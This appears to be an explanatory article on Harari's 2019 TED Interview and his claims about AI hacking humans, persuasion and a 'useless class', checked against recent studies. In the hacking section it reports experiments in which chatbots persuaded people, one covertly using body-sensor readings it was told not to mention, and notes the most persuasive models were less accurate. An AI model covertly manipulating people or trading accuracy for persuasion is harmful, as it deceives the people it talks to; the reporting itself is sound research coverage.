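# Yuval Noah Harari's TED Interview on AI, data and 2050

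## What was the interview, and what did Harari and Anderson discuss?

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who writes for general readers about the history of the human species and, increasingly, about artificial intelligence (AI). He specialises in world, medieval and military history and teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The IMF (2024) also listed a fellowship at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when it introduced him on its podcast. He became known for two books, *Sapiens*, which covers the human past, and *Homo Deus*, which speculates about a future in which people use biotechnology and AI to remake themselves. According to TED, *Sapiens* had sold eight million copies and *Homo Deus* four million by 2018.

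TED is the nonprofit that publishes the short "TED Talks" free online. Chris Anderson, a former journalist and magazine publisher, took over its conference in 2002 and was head of TED when the interview came out. In October 2018 he started a podcast, *The TED Interview*, to interview people who had already given a TED Talk. The guests were there to explain their ideas further and "in some cases, defend their thinking", as he put it in TED's *Preview our new podcast* (2018). He told CBS News, in *The TED Interview podcast offers a chance*, that ideas start conversations and are open to criticism, which a 15-minute talk leaves little room for.

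Harari's episode, "Yuval Noah Harari reveals the real dangers ahead", appeared on 17 July 2019 as the tenth of the second season. It runs for about 70 minutes. TED lists other episodes that season on related topics, with the technologist Kai-Fu Lee on AI and the future of work and the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee on the future of the economy. A video version on YouTube, titled "The Real Dangers Ahead", is listed as August 2022. That date can mislead, since by then Anderson had handed the podcast to the writer Steven Johnson, and the conversation, which predates the pandemic and ChatGPT, was three years old.

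No transcript or detailed notes of the episode were found, so the account below is based on the video's chapter titles and other texts in which Harari makes his arguments.

### Two earlier exchanges

Harari and Anderson had talked in public twice before, and full records of both conversations exist. The first took place in New York in February 2017, a month after Donald Trump became US president. It opened the TED Dialogues, a series Anderson began in response to the political upheaval of the time. They spoke for about an hour and took questions from the live audience and from Facebook. They mainly discussed nationalism, though AI came up repeatedly.

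The second exchange was much shorter, a 14-minute talk on fascism and data that Harari gave at TED2018 as a hologram, live from Tel Aviv. Harari (2018), in *Why fascism is so tempting*, distinguished fascism from nationalism by the obligations each imposes. Nationalists believe that their nation is unique and that they owe it something special, while fascists believe that their nation is supreme and that they owe nothing to anyone else, so family, truth and beauty must all give way. Fascists therefore judge a film or a school lesson only by whether it serves the nation. In the second half of the talk, Harari warned that AI could make dictatorships more efficient than democracies.

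Anderson then had about four minutes for questions. He asked whether corporations that control everyone's data were as worrying as governments, and suggested that customers could at least abandon a company. Harari answered that whoever controls the data is the real government, and that rising against such a company would be possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice. Anderson also asked him to guess whether humanity would have scraped through 30 years on, but Harari declined to predict. He said that people had overcome every crisis so far, but that a historian should never underestimate human stupidity.

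### The book behind the interview

Harari published *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* in August 2018, between that talk and the podcast. He presented it as the third in a sequence, after one book on the past and another on the distant future. Its 21 short chapters cover the present and the next few decades, on subjects that include work, liberty, war, religion, education and meditation. Harari's *In a world deluged by irrelevant information, clarity is power* introduced the book with questions about nuclear war, ecological collapse, technological disruption, fake news and what to teach children. Worrall's (2018) interview with him for *National Geographic*, *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*, centred on worry about the combination of rising nationalism and new technology.

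*Kirkus Reviews* called the book a tour de force, while Gavin Jacobson, in the *New Statesman*, dismissed it as banal self-help. Much of the disagreement comes from what readers expect of a book that spends a few pages on each of the world's largest problems. It is useful as an overview of the questions, but it gives a specialist in any one of them little to test.

A more damaging complaint arose in July 2019, the month of the podcast, when critics found that the Russian edition had softened passages about the Russian government. In the chapter on "post-truth", it replaced an example about Vladimir Putin's false statements over Crimea with one about Trump's false statements. The columnist Leonid Bershidsky called this cowardice. Harari replied that he had been warned that censors would block the book over a few examples, and that he would rather change those and reach Russian readers than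 publish nothing there. He added that the book still criticized the regime, though not by name. The trade-off is defensible, but awkward in a chapter about political lying.

### Three stories, and the loss of the last one

Class Central's *The Real Dangers Ahead*, an entry in a directory of online courses, lists the video's 17 chapter titles in order, starting with "Three big narratives". In *21 Lessons* Harari uses almost the same words for the three political stories that competed in the twentieth century. Fascists explained history as a struggle between nations, which one nation would win by force. Communists explained it as a struggle between classes, which a central system would end by making people equal, even if they lost their freedom. Liberals explained it as a struggle between liberty and tyranny, and accepted some inequality so that people could cooperate freely. Harari writes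 that the world had three stories to choose from in 1938, two in 1968, one in 1998 and none by 2018.

"What happened to liberalism" and "Why are people resentful" come next, and Harari had answered both questions in the 2017 dialogue. He said the liberal story promised that a globalised economy and liberalised politics would together produce something like paradise (TED, 2017). In his account, a large part of even the Western world stopped believing it in 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Trump's election. Harari thought the story was partly true, pointing out that more people now die from eating too much than from eating too little, and more from old age than from infectious disease. He also agreed with the angry voters that the political system no longer empowered ordinary people. But he rejected their remedy of going back to some earlier time when things felt secure, an idea he saw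 in Trump's America, in Putin's Russia and among Israelis who want to rebuild the ancient temple.

Anderson argued for a more material explanation, that people had lost their work and blamed the elites who had never asked their permission. Harari had said it did not matter whether people had good or bad reasons for abandoning the liberal story, but the reasons surely matter for what comes next. A better story will not solve the problem if the liberal one failed because many of its believers stopped benefiting from it.

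The fourth chapter, "The economic and military realities", probably concerns an argument from *Homo Deus*. Twentieth-century states had practical reasons to educate and care for the masses, because they needed factory workers and soldiers. If machines take over both roles, those reasons weaken, and Harari fears a "useless class" of people with neither economic value nor political power. The next two titles, "The counter warning" and "What can we do", are too vague to interpret. They are followed by "Who pays", a question that had come up in 2017 over a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Harari doubted then that the US government would ever tax Google and Apple to support Bangladeshi textile workers who had lost their jobs to machines.

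### Data

The middle of the conversation was about data, with chapters titled "Data colonization", "Data tax", "Value of data", "What's new" and "Surveillance capitalism". Harari uses "data colony" to mean a country whose data foreign powers or companies harvest and exploit. A data tax would presumably make those who profit from data pay for it, but it is unclear from the title alone which version the two men discussed or which of them proposed it. "Surveillance capitalism" is the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's name for business built on collecting records of people's behaviour to predict and influence it. Her book on the subject had come out six months before the episode.

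Harari had already argued at TED2018 that politics is a struggle to control the most important asset, which was once land, then machines, and is now becoming data. That claim is the basis for his fears of "digital dictatorship" and of "hacking" human beings, which means knowing people well enough to predict and steer them.

### Intelligence without feeling

The next two titles, "How do you define the goal" and "Connecting the dots", are also vague, and "Sentience and consciousness" follows them. Harari's position on this subject depends on a distinction he explained to Anderson in 2017 between intelligence, the ability to solve problems, and consciousness, the ability to feel things such as joy, boredom and pain. People confuse the two because they occur together in humans, other mammals and birds, and because we often use feelings to solve problems. They need not occur together in a machine.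 He said that computer intelligence had advanced enormously in 50 years, but computer consciousness had not advanced at all.

A machine could therefore outperform people at a task without feeling anything, so computers could replace us without having minds like ours, contrary to a common and comforting belief. A bank's algorithm does not need to understand hope or worry to decide who gets a loan. Harari allowed that a future elite might consist of non-conscious algorithms. His warnings about jobs and power depend only on machines being intelligent, and would stand even if he were wrong about machine consciousness.

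In the second half of the interview, Anderson suggested that humanity's purpose might be to serve as the universe's sentient beings, its centres of joy and love, and that machines could help to amplify that. Harari replied that cows, pigs and chickens are sentient too, and that he saw no evidence that people are more sentient than whales or cats. He also argued that sentience has no purpose. In his view, beings that can suffer should try to understand suffering and free themselves from it, and stop looking for a part in some cosmic drama.

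### Global threats and the power of fiction

The last two chapters are "Global threats" and "The power of fiction". Harari usually connects these subjects by explaining how large groups cooperate. He said in 2017 that humans can know only about 150 people well, and that larger groups depend on shared stories and the institutions built around them. He has never met most of the eight million people who share his Israeli citizenship, yet belief in a common nation lets them care about one another. Money, corporations and gods similarly have power because many people believe in them together.

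Harari argued that nations were once large enough to deal with their problems. His example was the Yellow River in China, where each tribe controlled a short stretch of the bank and none could prevent the floods alone. Once the tribes had merged into a single people, they could build dams and canals for the whole river. Today, he argued, everyone lives along the same "cyber river", and no single nation can regulate it. A country that bans a risky technology will soon feel pressure to lift the ban if a rival keeps developing it. He concluded that people need loyalty to humankind as well as to family and country.

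The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who was in the audience, objected that most of the world's governments are corrupt and asked why a global one would resemble Denmark more than Russia. He also pointed to CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a global problem that national governments had solved by agreement. Harari conceded the first point, saying that a world government would most likely not be a democracy and might look more like ancient China. He still thought it necessary, because states will sign a trade deal that benefits them all but will avoid a deal that requires sacrifices from them all, as on climate. He did not address the CFC example, but that example counts against his argument, because the governments that gave up those chemicals made sacrifices without any authority above them.

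Harari used the strong word "fiction" for what holds a nation together, and defended it with the test that something is real if and only if it can suffer. Germans suffered after the First World War, but Germany did not, because it has no mind. The test fails if taken literally, since mountains are real but cannot suffer. It works better as a guide to whose interests count, and a reader can accept it as one while still believing that laws, debts and borders are real, even though people made them and could unmake them.

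## Can an algorithm with enough data "hack" a human being?

In his argument about hacking, Harari says that fear, anger and attraction are processes in the body and brain, and that they leave physical traces sensors can record, such as a faster pulse or a lingering glance. With enough recordings, a computer can find the patterns that link these traces to what people feel and choose. Anyone who has those patterns can predict a person's choices and begin to steer them.

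According to The Sociable, Harari said at Davos in January 2018 that hacking a human being takes a lot of computing power and biometric data, meaning measurements of the body. TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018) reports him saying that the KGB and the Spanish Inquisition lacked the computing power and the biological knowledge to work out what people felt and wanted.

He returned to Davos in January 2020 with an equation. Harari, in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, gave it as:

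B × C × D = AHH

In Harari's formula, biological knowledge (B) multiplied by computing power (C) and data (D) equals the ability to hack humans (AHH). By data he meant data about the person being hacked. The World Economic Forum's *'The US should be proud of Huawei,' hackable humans* (2020) quotes his phrase "enough data about me" from the same meeting.

Multiplying the three factors is a stronger claim than adding them, because it means that a large amount of one can't make up for having almost none of another. This is how Harari explains why the Gestapo and the KGB failed to hack whole populations, despite wanting to. The factors have no units, so nobody can calculate a result, but evidence could still count against the equation's implication that hacking needs all three.

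His best-known example is from *21 Lessons*, where he writes that he was 21 before he realised he was gay, after years of denial. A program that tracked his eyes as he looked at images of men and women could have worked it out much earlier. A company could have used that information to choose its advertisements, and police in a country that punishes homosexuality could have used it against him.

It is a good example of knowing a person better than he knows himself, but nobody could have used that knowledge to make him straight. In his Davos speech, Harari groups these abilities together, moving in one sentence from understanding people to predicting their feelings, manipulating them and finally making their decisions, though each step needs its own evidence.

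### Inferring traits from behaviour

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, messages, posts on Reddit and Twitter, and the pictures people liked on Flickr. Harari is therefore right that computers can infer traits people have not disclosed. How much anyone should trust an inference about one person depends partly on how common the trait is.

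In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 50 (5%) have some trait. A test for it has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of people with the trait, and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of people without it. The test flags 45 of the 50 people with the trait, but it also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 people flagged, only 45, or 32%, have the trait.

More data can improve this considerably. Suppose a second test, just as accurate, examines only those 140 people and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would flag about 41 of the 45 who have the trait and about 10 of the 95 who do not, so roughly four in five of those flagged would have it. This is the best argument for Harari's faith in large amounts of data. But two signals about the same person are often wrong for the same reason. A man who reads about an illness because his sister has it will also search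 for it, buy books about it and visit the hospital, all of which could wrongly suggest that he has it himself.

The errors also matter more for some uses than for others. An advertiser loses almost nothing by showing 95 people the wrong advertisement, and still reaches a much better audience than it would by choosing at random. If the police arrest all 140 people, they arrest 95 by mistake, though that may not deter a dictator from using the system.

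### Reading emotions from the body

In the 2020 speech, Harari imagined a future North Korea where everyone wears a bracelet that monitors blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity. A citizen could clap and smile during the leader's speech, but the bracelet would reveal their anger. This would work only if anger affected the body differently from fear, excitement or a fever.

Facial expressions do not reliably show what a person feels. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and found that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict. But angry people often do not scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software can therefore measure a scowl perfectly and still misidentify the emotion. The review is older than today's AI models, but better software alone would not solve the problem, because it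 lies in how people behave.

A newer experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), gave 24 people virtual-reality headsets with built-in sensors. Each person held four conversations with a chatbot, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen. In half the conversations, the chatbot received the participant's heart-rate and pupil-size readings, along with instructions to infer their state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants did not know about this during the first two conversations.

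In those first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the readings and 2.33 without them. Across all four, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without. Even after the researchers told participants about the sensing, one said they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

This experiment resembles Harari's bracelet, but it does not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. When Wei and colleagues removed the readings, they also removed the instructions to infer a state and adapt to it, so either change could have made the difference. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the readings, and may have persuaded people by sounding more confident. A useful follow-up would keep the instructions but give the chatbot someone else's heartbeat, to test whether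 a person's own body data makes it more persuasive.

### Changing what people do

Researchers have much more evidence on persuasion, and several teams have separated the effect of knowing about a person from the effect of the arguments.

Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes, with either another person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Some opponents were given six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with those facts than when it was a human without them. Having the facts did not measurably help human opponents.

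Because of a calculation error, the paper originally reported that personalised GPT-4 also beat GPT-4 without personal data. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the odds 49% higher for the personalised version, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. The experiment was too small to settle whether personal data helped.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a far larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also published in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Some models received the person's starting opinion and reasons, and some training methods also used nine demographic and political details. On average, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points.

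Other changes increased persuasion much more. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Two versions of the same OpenAI model that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims in a conversation, but the most persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. In one of them, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, compared with 62% when it was told to use facts.

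Smaller experiments on personalisation have given mixed results. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested charity appeals written for particular kinds of reader. Correct tailoring made the appeals more effective in one of their two experiments. In the other, tailoring for the wrong kind of reader made them less effective, so false inferences about a reader can weaken persuasion.

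In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city with a flood problem and had an AI assistant argue against the experts' budget. The most persuasive version of the assistant had a neutral tone and did not refer to the person's job or hobbies. With every version, most people who had approved the experts' budget before the chat rejected it afterward.

AI can now also beat skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote almost 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did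 no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply and to have little to do with insight into the person.

Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Harari's claim, however, is about people's decisions, not just their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions under their own names. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The participants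 were paid volunteers and signing a petition takes little effort, but the effect on behaviour is still substantial.

It also suggests a use for personal data that experiments on tailored messages don't measure. If a short chat mainly mobilises people who already agree, a campaign gains a lot by knowing who they are, even if it sends them all the same message.

These results fit Harari's equation poorly. Untailored chatbots changed opinions and overturned decisions with no readings from the body and no data about the person, which puts two of his three factors near zero. If that counts as hacking, hacking does not need all three factors. Harari could answer that it does not count, since people can weigh an argument and reject it, while hacking exploits weaknesses they do not know they have. In that case the experiments leave his claim largely untested. They used little personal data, and years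 of searches, messages and purchases might reveal weaknesses that six demographic facts do not.

### Does Harari overstate the science?

In *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022), the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan accuses Harari of sacrificing science to sensationalism, making serious factual errors, giving few references and presenting speculation as certain. She also argues that he helps the companies he warns about, because telling the world that they can manipulate anyone repeats their sales pitch and makes the manipulation seem inevitable.

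The Davos speech gives her some support. Harari said there that people "are now hackable animals", as though science had settled it, and that some companies and governments would "soon" be able to hack everyone. Later in the speech he said technology's dangers were only possibilities, but a listener could easily miss that qualification and remember only the earlier statement.

Harari's standing answer to doubts about accuracy is that an algorithm does not have to know you perfectly, only better than you know yourself, and most people do not know themselves very well. This is a fair reply. In the invented example above, a 32% chance of having a trait is poor evidence, but someone in denial might still learn something from it.

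The reply does not support his claim about control, though. Most people already know their own politics, and a company gains no special power to change a person's views by knowing them too. The small gain from personal data in the 2025 experiments supports Narayanan's suspicion that the sales pitch is exaggerated. But she and Harari were arguing about data and surveillance, and the larger effects have come from the quality of a machine's arguments.

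### From sensors to words

Harari has since moved in the same direction. In an essay for *The Economist* in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he argued that AI had hacked language, which he called the operating system of human civilisation. His new worry was that a chatbot could form close friendships with millions of people at once and use those friendships to change their opinions, without feeling anything itself. He cited Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after claiming publicly that a chatbot was sentient, and asked what else such a machine could get people to do.

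Harari went further in 2026. He told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for *El País*, that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent things, while a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or kill someone. In a lecture at Oxford, reported by InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026), he predicted that machines would produce more and more of the words in people's heads, much as they now produce most furniture. People who identify with their thoughts would then have handed their identity to the machines. In London that October, he said that "everything made of words will be taken over by AI", according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

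Harari's shift to language fits the evidence better than the bracelet did, since chatbots have persuaded people with words alone. His claim about intimacy is harder to judge. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some models had access to earlier conversations, some had a profile of the person from a survey, and some had neither. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

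So regular conversation, even without much data, may be enough to make a chatbot a companion. It could also offset the way the chatbot's influence fades, because someone who talks to it every day hears its arguments again before the effect of the last ones has worn off. It is less clear whether closeness itself makes people easier to persuade. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a warm manner on its own made the assistant less persuasive, but that warmth consisted of greetings, praise and emojis from a stranger, which is very different from the friendship Harari has in mind.

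## Will AI create a "useless class" by 2050?

Harari's argument about work requires only that machines do people's jobs well enough and cheaply enough, not that they can read or steer people. *The rise of the useless class* (Harari, 2017), an extract from *Homo Deus*, describes the members of that class as "unemployable" as well as unemployed, meaning that no job exists that they could do.

### Why this time might be different

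People have long feared that machines would cause mass unemployment, and Harari admits that these fears have been wrong so far. He argues that earlier machines competed mainly with human muscles, so people moved into work that needed their minds, but AI now competes with minds as well. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an *Atlantic* essay adapted from *21 Lessons*, Harari (2018) says that we know of no third kind of skill, beyond the manual and the cognitive, in which people will always have an edge.

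In *Homo Deus* he argues more abstractly that every animal is a collection of algorithms shaped by natural selection, and that a calculation gives the same result whether carbon or silicon performs it. He therefore sees no reason to think that any human ability will stay beyond the reach of machines forever. Employers also don't need a complete artificial human to replace a worker. A hunter-gatherer had to make spear points, find mushrooms and bandage wounds, but a cardiologist uses a narrow range of abilities at work, and a machine has to match only those.

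Machines also have two advantages no individual worker can have, which Harari calls connectivity and updatability. The World Health Organization cannot instantly teach every doctor about a new disease, but an operator could update billions of AI doctors within a second. Two self-driving cars that meet at a junction can act as parts of one system, while two human drivers may misread each other. Harari concludes that it could make sense to replace everyone in some occupations, even if a few individuals still do the job better than the machine. A shared system can also spread mistakes. Harari responds in *21 Lessons* that a network can run many different algorithms, so a patient could consult a hundred AI doctors.

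New jobs will appear, but Harari doubts that the people who lose the old ones will be able to do them. He told Anderson in the 2017 dialogue that farm workers had moved into low-skill factory jobs, and factory workers later into low-skill service jobs, so most of them never had to become experts. In TED's transcript, he asks how a 50-year-old Walmart cashier becomes a designer of virtual worlds. Even if the cashier manages it, AI may learn to do that job ten years later, and she will have to start again. In the *Atlantic* essay, he says some people may have the schooling but lack the mental stamina to keep starting over.

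This is the most original part of the argument because it doesn't require a shortage of jobs. A country could have millions of vacancies and still have millions of people who can't fill them.

### Why irrelevance worries him more than exploitation

Harari compares supporters of Brexit and Trump in 2016 with the revolutionaries of Russia, China and Cuba. The revolutionaries were vital to the economy but had no political power, whereas many voters in 2016, he says, still had political power but feared that they were losing their economic worth. In his account, an ordinary man in 1938 could see himself in a propaganda poster of a heroic steelworker, while an ordinary man in 2018 heard about blockchain, genetic engineering and machine learning and suspected that none of it was about him.

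Exploited workers can put pressure on their employer by going on strike, because the employer loses money when they stop working. Harari thinks irrelevance is "much harder to struggle against" because people whose work no one needs don't have this leverage.

Pensioners complicate this view. Most no longer work, yet in many democracies they are among the groups politicians are most afraid to offend, because they vote. Harari's fear must therefore be that people without economic value will eventually lose the vote, or that the vote will stop mattering. Unlike a 25-year-old who has never found work, pensioners also have savings, a lifetime of past contributions and working children who expect to be old themselves one day.

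### What 2050 means in the argument

Harari doesn't forecast mass unemployment in 2050. He told Anderson that nobody knows what the job market will look like in 2040 or 2050, and that many new jobs might appear. In the *Atlantic* essay, he writes that a useless class "might emerge" by 2050. The date matters because someone has to decide now what to teach children who will be adults by then. The education chapter of *21 Lessons*, which *Wired UK* published as an extract and REDEF shared, starts from the fact that a baby born in 2018 will be in its early thirties in 2050.

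Harari's answer is to teach fewer facts. Schools concentrated on information when it was scarce and assumed that pupils would later assemble it into a picture of the world. Longreads' *What Do I Do in the 21st Century* (2018) quotes his description of that assumption and presents his alternative as the mental and emotional flexibility to live through decades of change. In the book, he ranks the ability to learn new things and keep one's balance in unfamiliar situations above any particular skill.

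Harari's advice is sensible but hard to turn into lessons. Teachers know how to teach algebra and can check whether pupils have learned it. Harari doesn't explain how they would teach emotional balance to a class of thirty, or how anyone would know whether it had worked.

Harari is less careful in *Homo Deus*, where he cites a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who judged 47% of American jobs to be at high risk from computers. He writes that there is a 99% probability that telemarketers and insurance underwriters will lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033. But Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations computers could technically take over, not whether or when employers would actually replace the workers.

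### The economists' reply

Many economists think Harari pays too little attention to the work that automation creates. David Autor (2024), a labour economist at MIT, argues that tools usually make expertise more useful rather than replace it. A chainsaw, for example, helps someone who knows how to fell a tree but is dangerous for someone who doesn't. He hopes that AI, used well, will let more people do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts, and so restore some of the middle-class jobs that earlier automation and globalisation removed.

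Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours and AI takes over six of them. Each contract now needs four human hours, so lawyers keep the same amount of work only if clients order two and a half times as many contracts. They might, since contracts would be much cheaper. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the hours, demand has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep the amount of human work the same. If AI takes over 90% of the hours, demand has to grow tenfold, and if it takes over all of them, more demand can't preserve any human work.

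Autor's case is therefore strongest when AI does part of a job and customers want much more of the product. It weakens as the human part shrinks. Harari uses chess as an example. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved so much that the human partner added nothing. In 2017 Google's AlphaZero taught itself chess in four hours and played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most jobs lack, but it shows that people who work well with a computer may stop being useful as the computer improves.

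Economists have another argument, called comparative advantage, that applies even if AI becomes better than people at everything. Suppose an hour of compute, meaning the chips and computing capacity that AI runs on, can produce either 100 contracts or ten lessons, while a person can produce one contract or one lesson in an hour. Each lesson the AI teaches means ten fewer contracts, while each lesson the person teaches means only one fewer. Society therefore gets more of both if the AI drafts contracts and the person teaches.

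This guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that they can live on it. If an hour of compute costs five dollars, a machine's lesson costs 50 cents, and a school that considers a teacher's lesson equally good won't pay her more than 50 cents for an hour's work. People keep decent wages only if compute stays expensive, or if customers will pay extra for a human. Harari's word "useless" doesn't fit a teacher in that position, but she still couldn't earn a living.

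### What has happened to jobs so far

The best American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that handles wages for many US employers. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compares employment before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

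They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, it grew by about 10%.

Young workers fared worse. Between 2022 and 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and they did not dismiss more of them.

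The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their work, much as Autor would expect. Young workers also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on practice.

It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but the gap halved to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who had degrees. Graduate employment may have weakened for some other reason, or AI may affect graduates because it is good at what they studied. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP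 records than in national surveys. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer jobs.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI caused a fall in youth hiring in Canada, and hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In the euro area, the unemployment rate of people aged 25 to 29 barely changed, from 8.9% in early 2023 to 9.0% in early 2026 (ECB, 2026), though employment of younger workers has recently been shrinking.

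The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) also reports a slowdown in the employment of young people, but says it is too early to measure AI's total effect on jobs. The first layoffs that employers blame on AI are mainly in finance and IT, though the Treasury warns that some employers use AI as a cover for other reasons. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

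None of this amounts to a useless class. Total employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the ADP records fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones. Those young people may have wanted different jobs, but employers still had a use for them. Harari worried most about middle-aged workers who would have to start again, but they have not been the first to suffer, because their experience has protected them so far.

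Experience may not protect the next generation, since people acquire it in junior jobs. A law firm that stops hiring trainees saves money this year and has fewer experienced lawyers in 2040. If AI can do the senior work by then, the firm will have guessed correctly, and Harari's fear will look much more realistic.

Workers could also lose bargaining power while keeping their jobs, because an employer who can use a machine instead has less reason to agree to a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined base pay and found that employers had mostly changed how many people they hired, not how much they paid. This is only mildly reassuring, because pay usually changes slowly.

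### Two of his predictions: software and nursing

In the education chapter, Harari warns that parents might have their children learn the programming language C++, only to find that by 2050 AI writes software far better than people. He was far too cautious about the date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in AI's score on software engineering tests from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, and by late 2026 AI was writing much of the code at leading technology companies. In the *Atlantic* essay, he expected human intelligence to stay far ahead in many fields for at least a few more decades.

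Programming is also where the effect on jobs is easiest to see. France's statistics institute, INSEE (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both the United States and France, while the value the industry produces has risen. It expects young people entering the labour market to bear much of the adjustment. So demand for software has grown, but not by enough to keep everyone employed, as in the contract example where clients order only twice as many.

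Harari also predicted that AI would replace many doctors before it replaced nurses. A doctor who mainly diagnoses known diseases takes in information and produces a judgement, while a nurse needs dexterity and tact to change a frightened patient's bandage. The order looks right, since AI has become good at diagnosing illness from written information and no robot can do a nurse's round.

Being able to diagnose is not enough for a machine to replace a doctor, who also examines patients, explains the options and takes responsibility when something goes wrong. In *Reboot for the AI Revolution*, a *Nature* essay excerpted by The Living Library, Harari (2017) himself expected AI to take over routine diagnosis and leave more money to pay human experts for medical research and new surgical techniques. This is close to Autor's argument, although Harari added that creating such jobs might be easier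 than retraining people to fill them.

He has also found something like the third kind of work that he said nobody knew of. A priest at a wedding repeats a set text and signs a certificate, so a machine could do the job more easily than it could drive a truck. Yet priests, unlike drivers, don't worry about automation. In a 2022 summary of his views by Nordic Business Forum, Harari explains that people sometimes want someone who can feel things, not just solve their problem. Nurses, teachers and carers may be safer for the same reason. The number of people such work could employ, and their wages, depend on how much everyone else has to spend.

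### Basic income and the countries it would miss

Harari's main remedy in *21 Lessons* is to protect people rather than jobs. He argues that governments that try to save every job will slow down useful inventions, and that many of the jobs are dull anyway. He would rather make sure that people have food, health care, education and some standing in society whether or not they have a job. For those who can still work, he wants governments to build adult education systems on the scale of the ones they built for children in the twentieth century.

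A universal basic income is the best-known version of this idea. Harari called it a good start in 2017 but found both "universal" and "basic" unclear. "Basic" once meant food and shelter. Most people would now include schooling, but that could mean six years or a doctorate. If expensive treatments one day let people live to 120, a government would have to decide whether those are basic too. The definition matters more here than for today's welfare payments, because people who can't find work would have no other way to pay for what it leaves out.

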